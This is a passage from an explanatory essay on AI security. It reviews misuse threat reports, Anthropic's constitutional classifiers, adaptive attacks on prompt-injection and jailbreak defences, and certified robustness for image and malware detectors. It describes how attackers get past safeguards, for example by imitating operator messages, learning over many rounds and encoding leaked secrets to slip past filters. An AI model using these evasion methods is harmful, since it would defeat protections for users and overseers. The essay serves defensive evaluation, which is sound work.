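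In its September report, Anthropic describes more briefly what it changed after individual cases. After finding a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws, it banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. Google said in February that it had disabled accounts and strengthened its security controls and Gemini models against misuse. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says only in general terms that each disrupted operation "enables us to refine our defenses".

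### A catalogue of attacks on AI

Companies can share techniques more easily if they use the same names for them. ATT&CK comes from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, which also maintains a catalogue called ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that ATLAS follows the stages of an ordinary break-in and adds techniques specific to machine learning. An attacker might find out which model a product uses, then gain access through its programming interface, plant a backdoor in the model to keep that access, and finally steal data or manipulate the model's answers.

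The injection into the AI vendor's sandbox belongs in ATLAS because it targeted an AI system. The Russian group used AI as a tool against ordinary computers, so its self-repairing malware belongs in ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that runs many stages of an attack by itself, the ability that made their highest-scoring case so dangerous. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

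Threat reports also list indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an attack, such as a server's address or a malicious file's hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents). Krawczyk and colleagues propose indicators for AI systems, including suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts. They give the hashes of several malicious model files found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

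An ordinary hash of a file changes completely if the attacker alters one byte. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes. A program compares two codes by counting the positions where they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position. With much longer codes, a small difference suggests that one file is a modified copy of the other.

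This should catch lazy copying. But a rule that flags everything within a certain distance is itself a detector, and an attacker can evade it by changing the file until it is far enough away. Prompt injections are even harder to match because attackers can reword them endlessly. Krawczyk and colleagues leave testing their indicators in practice to future work.

They also found that existing collections are patchy. The AI Incident Database covered 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but most reports contain only basic details, and many describe accidents, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. AVID, a database of weaknesses in AI systems, had 40 entries. One collection of 602,000 prompt-injection attempts has no labels, so developers would have to add them before training a classifier on it.

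### Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can also start from written rules and generate training examples from them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used this approach to protect its models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. The process has six steps.

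1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the first part includes purifying restricted chemicals and the second includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category and answers to them.
3. Programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developer adds ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.
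4. The developer trains two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the model's answer while the model is writing it.
5. People try to break the protected system for money.
6. The developer revises the rules, the data and the classifiers' thresholds.

A developer could use a threat report at step 1 of this process. If investigators discover a new kind of misuse, the developer can add a rule and generate thousands of examples without waiting for more real cases.

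The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful. Its training minimises a standard language-modelling term plus

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_k),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_k$ is the estimate after $k$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from $y$. Because every token counts, the classifier learns to recognise harmful answers early. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

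For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range roughly 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the graders required full detail, the best report succeeded on five questions.

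One report had seemed to succeed on all ten, but a programming error had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier's signal to stop. The failure was in the system around the classifier rather than in the classifier itself, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues' advice to consider whole systems.

The system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers, this time on rules about chemical weapons. The new classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic, and more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions. They also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

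These two results describe different systems, so they shouldn't be combined. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused almost half of its users' requests, while the practical version's resistance to jailbreaks was measured only with automated tests.

The success rates also depend heavily on the set of attacks. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human participants' prompts against a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers. About 14% succeeded, compared with 86% of the generated jailbreaks. The participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers were less harmful even from a model without them.

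### A cheaper successor

Testers later got past these classifiers and two intermediate designs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request, since an answer may look harmless without its context. This made the system more robust but required 50% more computation. To reduce that, they had a small classifier check every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

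In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the main model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The combination helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe also needed a different training method. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them later becomes harmful. If every token counts equally and both kinds of answer are equally common, the probe learns to give that beginning a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at token $t$ by

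$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t / \tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s / \tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, the sum covers all the positions $s$ in the answer, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Training then concentrates on the places where the probe already suspects harm, and the harmless beginning hardly counts.

People tested all four designs on eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Computing power is relative to the older design.

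| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is the clearest improvement. The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the testers found so few serious weaknesses. At the older design's rate, they would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000 queries. If weaknesses turned up independently, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody got all eight questions answered in half the usual detail. But the designs protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions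 changed partway through the series.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before they introduced the new architecture.

### Did the reports make the models safer?

Threat reports show that information about real attacks reached the people who build defences, but they seldom include measurements of how much the defences improved as a result. A company could measure this by training the same classifier with and without the data from an incident, setting both versions to the same false-positive rate, and comparing how much later misuse each one catches. Guru and colleagues list the changes to Anthropic's classifiers but don't include such a comparison.

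The measurements for Constitutional Classifiers are much better, but the classifiers learned mainly from written rules and synthetic examples, and their testers were paid volunteers. The exchange classifier comes closest to an improvement traceable to an attack. Testers found weaknesses, engineers changed the design in response, and further testing found about half as many serious weaknesses per query. This suggests real incidents could be just as useful, though it isn't evidence that they have been.

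Companies also can't report misuse they don't detect. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and that they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues picked accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. In their data, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

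Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the riskier attackers' share of bans. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 riskier ones. If the company catches 20% of each group, it bans 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so the riskier ones make up 33% of bans. If it then learns to catch half of the riskier group, it bans 250 of them and the same 200 low-risk accounts, and the share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed. Guru and colleagues do have some evidence of a real change, since more of the accounts were doing things that make sense only inside a network the attacker has already entered.

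A classifier trained on detected misuse also inherits the gaps in detection, just as a malware detector is rarely trained on its own confident mistakes. Stolen access keys make this worse because unnoticed misuse may be labelled in the training data as a legitimate customer's work.

More sharing would fill some of these gaps. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the plan, and that part may look innocent. But companies can't freely exchange their users' conversations, and Guru and colleagues anonymised their data before publishing it. File hashes are easier to share, but they soon become useless against a group that rebuilds its malware whenever a security product detects it. A detailed description of a technique stays useful for longer, but it is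 more useful to other criminals too. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers out of their paper for security reasons.

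## Testing defences against adaptive attackers

Developers can also test a new defence on records of past attacks. They run the defence on a few hundred known jailbreaks or prompt injections and count how many still succeed. This static evaluation takes little effort and tests every defence on the same attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers judge most defences for language models this way, or with general-purpose attacks that aren't adapted to the defence.

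A low success rate on old attacks may only mean that the defence recognises them. Suppose 95 of 100 stored injections contain the word "urgent". A filter that blocks any text with that word cuts the attack success rate on this set to 5% or less, but an attacker can defeat it by leaving the word out.

The model may also have resisted the old attacks before anyone added the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and banking tasks while some of the material it reads contains an injection. When the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the benchmark's standard injection worked only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have scored well.

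Stored attacks also tend to work best against the model they were developed on. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved the messages from 62 successful attacks on three language models and sent them again unchanged. The messages worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 11.8% of trials against the other two. Testing a new model only with attacks saved from older ones therefore underestimates what the same attackers could do to it.

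### Broken defences for image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner studied ten methods for detecting adversarial images and got past all of them. An attacker who knows about a detector can add its score to the search objective and look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides the slope that an attack like PGD follows. The researchers beat six of the seven completely and the other partly. In one method, they replaced the step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating the gradient. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, did not depend on masking.

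By 2020, many designers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences and broke them all (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). Designers know their own defence best, but they also want it to work, so it is tempting to stop looking for weaknesses once a few attacks have failed.

None of these studies drew a random sample of defences, so we can't use their counts to estimate what share of all defences would fail. But the studies show that a published robustness figure could be badly wrong, even if it came from an attempted adaptive test.

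### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in October 2025, with twelve defences. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on attacks, some put a separate filter around it, and two relied on a check whose details the attacker wasn't supposed to know. The attacks all followed the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
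2. Send them to the defended system and score how close each came to the attacker's goal.
3. Keep the most promising ones.
4. Use them, and the system's responses, to produce better candidates.

The researchers ran this loop in four ways. A gradient attack calculates which replacement words should help, but it is unreliable on text, and they used it against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model gets five tries per session, and training adjusts its weights after many sessions. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts without further training, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10, which gives the search more information than a pass-or-fail result would. In the fourth method, people wrote the attacks for a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

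Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One example is Spotlighting, which marks off the text an agent reads from the instructions it should follow. The table gives success rates for AgentDojo's fixed injection and for the search attack, with and without Spotlighting. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections.

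| Model | No defence, fixed | No defence, adaptive | Spotlighting, fixed | Spotlighting, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |

Among the models where Spotlighting visibly reduced the fixed attack's success rate, the lowest rate was 1%, on a model that let through only 5% of attacks without it. Against the search attack, Spotlighting made no real difference on three of the four models. It may have helped on the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack had shown no difference because it never worked, with or without Spotlighting. But the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a good deal from run to run.

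As a group, people were still better attackers than the programs. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, since it counts a success by any participant but gives the program only one run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

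The twelve defences did not include systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. Nasr and colleagues left these out of the search tests because most of the attacks would certainly have failed, so their results provide little evidence about designs that limit what a deceived agent can do.

### Training on known attacks

Three of the twelve defences are directly relevant to whether contact with attackers makes a model robust, because their developers trained the models on attacks. Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign are defences against prompt injection.

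| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% success on a standard set of harmful requests |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Search | 96% success, against a reported 2% for the fixed attack |

The StruQ attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task. This is harmless, but it shows that outside text can take control of the model. Most of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system's operator. The models had apparently learned to ignore the injections they saw in training without learning the general rule that they should not follow instructions in retrieved text.

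Nasr and colleagues compare this with the early failures of image models trained on weak or precomputed attacks. The failure of these three defences is therefore evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but much weaker evidence against training with an attacker that keeps learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

Automatic scoring can also exaggerate an attacker's success. During the StruQ tests, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases, which were not evidence of how well the defence worked.

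### The first turn and the fifteenth

Jain and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much a static or one-shot test misses. In one of its 21 scenarios, the defending model assesses a supplier and the attacker writes one answer in the supplier's questionnaire. In another, the model recommends whether to accept a scientific paper and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. The attacker is a language model that gets up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defender starts afresh each time.

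| Defending model | Success, first round only | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the same 945 contests, scored at different points. The success rate was still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computing power. In an earlier version of the work, a conference abstract, Jain and colleagues reported success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

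The increase could come from having more attempts or from learning between them. To separate the two, the researchers gave some attackers 15 attempts with no memory of earlier ones. In three scenarios, these attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers with memory won 13 of 36. The test is small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

The averages also hide the models' different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 gave away another user's password in 9 of 15 contests, while the other two models did so once each. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a forged change to the reviewers' scores in 8 of 15, and the others never did. A company choosing a model by its average score could therefore pick the one most vulnerable in its intended use. When the researchers added a paragraph telling models to distrust later text that contradicted the original material, successful attacks in the forged-review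 scenario fell from 13 of 45 to none, but those in the password scenario stayed at 18 of 45.

Small changes in scoring also affected the results. The main rules gave 108 successes in the 945 contests. A broader rule, which searched the whole output for forbidden content and so counted refusals that quoted it, gave 152. None of the models could use real tools here, so a "success" means a forbidden statement or decision, and no money or data moved.

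### The filter that never leaked

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three invented secrets into a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages a round, kept the five that came closest, and tried variations on these as well as new approaches in the next round. The researchers compared nine configurations. With no defence, the model revealed everything by round 9. The table shows the other eight. A leak counts as severe if it scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

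| Defence | First severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | Round 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | Round 49 |
| Marking the user's messages as data | Round 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | Round 247 |
| Stating the security rules at both the start and the end | Round 277 |
| Filtering the model's answers | None in 500 rounds |
| All six defences together | None in 500 rounds |
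| All except the answer filter | None in 500 rounds, but 23 minor leaks |

A short test would have made the defences look safer than they were, because the attacks usually achieved little for many rounds and then succeeded in a single round. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the worst leak past the rules at both ends of the prompt scored 0.05, but by round 277 the worst leak scored 0.95.

The answer filter blocks any reply that contains text from the developer's instructions. Alone or combined with the other defences, it let through no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. Deep and colleagues conclude that ordinary program code should enforce security, because attackers cannot use persuasion to get around a text comparison. The argument is good, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program also looked for exact pieces of the instructions. A reply that spelled out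 a password letter by letter or encoded it would have passed the filter and counted as safe.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem. A defence that uses the same judge as the test and blocks everything the judge flags gets a perfect score by definition, even if the judge misses some attacks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded leaks would escape both programs. Most of these researchers work for a company that sells AI security testing, and they give no figures for how the defences affected ordinary requests. Their simplest recommendation, which needs no filter, is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions.

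### An adversarially trained detector

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to make adaptive tests practical for routine use. A language model uses earlier injections and their success rates to infer the likely type of defence, then writes a new injection. It has six rounds, and its only feedback is the number of successes. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, from 0.0% to 28.0%.

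PIGuard did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In these cases AutoDojo succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had spelled out the task. A malicious entry on a to-do list needs no suspicious wording, so it can look like any other entry.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, tried to detect such cases by taking the user's request into account. Their detector examines each sentence of a document and deletes the ones it considers malicious. An existing language model, $\phi$, turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a request $q$ and a document $s$, the detector calculates

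$$x_j = \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j}),$$

where $s_{-j}$ is the document without sentence $j$. The difference measures what the sentence adds in this context. A sentence about transferring money changes little if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and a lot if the user asked for hotel reviews. A small neural network then classifies the sentence from this difference and from the sentence's own numbers.

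Without adversarial training, the detector let through 0.0% of AgentDojo's fixed injections and 8.0% of AutoDojo's. With the detector, the agent completed 57.6% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 65.8% without a defence and 44.5% with PIGuard.

The researchers then trained versions of the model on altered injections. Some were made by taking a single gradient step on the numbers representing the text, and the result need not correspond to any real sentence. Others were paraphrases written by a language model. Training on either kind reduced AutoDojo's success rate, to 0% on AgentDojo in the best settings, though the models completed somewhat fewer tasks. Training on paraphrases usually preserved ordinary performance slightly better. The result for the gradient-step injections resembles Bostani and colleagues' finding that malware detectors can learn from examples that match no working program.

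In banking tasks, the agent became more robust with almost no loss of usefulness, but in software-development tasks on GitHub it lost much of its usefulness for a small gain in security. The reported curves connect only the best settings, which a developer would have to find in advance.

A 0% attack success rate under AutoDojo is also a much weaker result than 0% against a determined attacker. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues' search attacks succeeded between 49% and 71% of the time, depending on the agent's model. Their attacker had up to 800 queries and could see the filter's confidence score. Nobody has yet reported such an attack on the new detector. Two of its three designers also helped create AutoDojo. Still, unlike the three defences trained on known attacks, the new detector has passed a test in which the attacker could adapt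 to it.

### A 1% chance, a hundred times

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and over a 99% chance in 500. The defence will therefore probably fail against anyone who can try a hundred times without consequences.

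If the attempts aren't independent, the true chance may be lower. An average of 1% could also mean that one agent in 100 falls for every attack and the other 99 fall for none. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is then 1%, the same as for a single attempt.

In Nasr and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, successful searches needed a median of 73.5 queries. If every query in every scenario had the same chance of success, attacks would succeed in half of all scenarios within roughly that many queries and in more than 99.9% within 800. They actually succeeded in only 47%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and more queries helped little in those.

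The true chance may also be higher, because attackers learn. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, 3 of the 945 attacks succeeded in the first round. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed in about 4.7% of contests, but the attackers won 11.4%. Three successes are too few for a precise prediction, but the control without memory also suggests that attackers learn. Attackers can also look for the weakest target, while a test usually averages over all targets.

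A developer can't calculate an attacker's chance of success over many attempts from the success rate of a single attempt. The developer has to test the defence with as many attempts as a real attacker could make, and report how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

### What a successful attack proves

Nasr and colleagues say that a defence can't be considered robust if any adaptive attack of the kind they use succeeds against it. This follows if "robust" means that no attack allowed by the threat model succeeds. A designer might object that some of the search results fall outside the threat model, since few outsiders could see a filter's confidence score, for instance. But secrecy may not help much. Against MELON, which compares two runs of the agent to spot injections, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the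 time with it.

If "robust" means that attacks succeed less often, a single successful attack is little evidence that a defence failed. The test is to compare success rates with and without the defence, for the same attacker and budget. By that measure, Spotlighting did not help on Gemini 2.5 Pro and may have helped somewhat on GPT-5 Mini.

The right meaning depends on the harm. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon may need to work only once, because the user can pass on the answer. A thief who plants injections has to deceive each victim's agent separately, so lowering the success rate from 30% to 3% would spare nine victims in ten. But this assumes the thief doesn't find a better injection and reuse it. Replayed attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time, which suggests that reuse is a real danger.

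A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is strong, because the attacker may have been unskilled, short of time or unlucky. Nasr and colleagues note that an evaluation cannot prove that a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken.

### The value of raising the cost

Some researchers reply that security rarely means making attacks impossible. Rando and colleagues mention the view that combining imperfect safeguards may be enough, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Google scrambled files in Gmail with a similar aim, making successful changes harder to find but not impossible.

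Whether a higher cost deters anyone depends on what a failed attempt costs. An attack pays if

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of a success and $c$ the cost of an attempt. Suppose a success is worth $100 and an attempt costs one cent. The attack pays as long as more than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so lowering $p$ from 30% to 3% deters nobody. If each failure instead gets the attacker's account closed and a new one costs $5, the attack stops paying below about 5%, and the same improvement is enough.

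Measured increases in the effort an attack takes have often been small. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries in successful searches from 13 to 46. An attacker might hardly notice the extra queries, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. That standard is reasonable for a bank or a government, though a day on such a cluster may well be more than a petty fraudster would spend.

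### What a test report should state

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the attacker tried and what the defence cost its users. A credible report should state:

- Access: whether the attacker had the model's weights, its scores, its visible reasoning or only the final result, and whether they knew which defence was in place.
- Budget: how much computing power, money and time the attacker had and, if people took part, how many and how skilled they were.
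- Attempts: how many tries the attacker got at each target, and whether the rate counts successful tries or targets that fell at least once.
- Adaptation: whether the attacker designed the attack for this defence, learned from its responses, and started a new search after the defence was finished.
- Clean performance: how well the system handled ordinary requests at the same settings, including how many it wrongly refused.

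The report should give the same figures for the undefended system, or readers will credit a defence with what the model already did without it. It should also name the exact model version. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so an attack that fails a month later may have been run against a different version.

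## Defences with guarantees

To guarantee that a defence works against a class of attacks, such as every image change below a certain size, a designer proves that no attack in the class can succeed. Even thorough testing cannot give this guarantee, because it covers only the attacks somebody tried. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call a defence certified if it has such a proof and empirical if it has only withstood testing.

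Adversarial training is an empirical defence, since a stronger attack than PGD may still succeed. A certificate guarantees that no attack in a specified class, including attacks not yet invented, can change the model's prediction for a particular photograph. It doesn't cover attacks outside that class.

The most direct way to certify an image is to have a program check all the allowed changes to it exactly. As of 2019, this worked only for moderately sized networks, with up to about 100,000 internal values. Faster methods calculate an upper limit on the damage any allowed change could do. If that limit is too high, the image is not certified, even though there may be no attack that would succeed on it.

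### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gets around the size problem by treating the network as a black box. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

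where $c$ ranges over the classes and $\sigma$ is the noise level.

When an attacker changes the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly too. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so only a limited share of the votes can change. Suppose there are two classes and $f$ gives the correct one to a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier with this same $p$ would lose the most votes if the image moved by $\delta$. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its share of correct votes falls to

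$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\|\delta\|$ is the straight-line distance between the two images. The correct class keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever $\|\delta\|$ is less than the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

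With a noise level of 0.5 and a majority of 90%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. A change of size 0.5 could cut the majority to as low as 61%, and a change of size 0.64 could cut it to 50%. With more than two classes, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the most common class and the runner-up.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody could certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because some classifier with the same shares would fail just beyond the certified radius.

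No one can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, and certifying a large radius takes a large sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is above about 93%, which gives a radius of 0.75 at a noise level of 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.91, but the network has to run 100,000 times for each image.

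### What a radius covers

Cohen and colleagues certified models on ImageNet. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

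More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. These figures are from 2019 and are not the limit of the method.

The radii are also smaller than they may look. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 to one pixel value, 25 to each of a hundred values, or 8 to each of a thousand. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a change spread evenly across them could alter each by only about two-thirds of a level. RobustBench's attacks on ImageNet models may alter each value by up to 4 levels, which can add up to a distance of about 6.1. Even a photograph certified at radius 3.0 might therefore be misclassified after one of those attacks.

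A limit on distance is nearly useless for programs. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) contrast malware with a phishing email that contains a bank's logo. The phisher has to keep changes to the logo small because the victim must still recognise it. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can add any amount of material as long as the program still runs. In Drebin's lists of 0s and 1s, adding a single feature moves an app by a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.64 wouldn't cover even that change.

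Researchers have adapted smoothing to the raw bytes of programs, but Herzog and colleagues say the resulting certificates still cover only edits of limited size. According to Gimenez and colleagues, one such method also made the detector much less accurate.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

A useful guarantee for malware has to limit the kind of change instead of its size. Attackers usually add material, because removing it may break the program. A monotone detector is one whose malware score $f$ never falls when features increase:

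$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x'),$$

where $x \le x'$ means that every feature is at least as high in $x'$ as in $x$. In the linear example from earlier sections, the attacker cancelled a score of $+4$ by adding features worth $-0.9$ each. A monotone linear detector has no negative weights, so the attacker can add as many features as they like and the score will never drop.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector for Windows programs. They examined in which direction an attacker could easily change each of about 200,000 features. An attacker can import an extra library without using it, but can't easily stop importing one that the malware needs. The researchers kept features that were easy to change in only one direction and dropped those that were easy to change in both, such as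 the internet addresses a program contacts.

Incer and colleagues rewrote other features to fit. An attacker can easily replace one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) with another, which would lower one feature and raise another. They therefore merged all the packer features into one that records whether the program uses any packer. They also reversed the digital signature features, so that each is 1 when a particular trusted company has not signed the program. An attacker can easily strip off a signature but would struggle to get a real one.

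On average over five test dates, an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% at 1.0%. Incer and colleagues call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The monotone detector also used only about half the features, so the monotone constraint alone may have caused a smaller loss.

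The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector already catches. Drift reduces the share of malware it catches, so a monotone detector needs retraining as much as any other. One trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at the time and 44% in June 2014, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

A defender can recover most of the lost performance by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one does. In one combination, the monotone detector caught 56% of malware, the ordinary one caught 69%, and together they caught 73% at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker limited to the changes that Incer and colleagues considered easy could not hide any of the 56%, but might still hide the other 17%.

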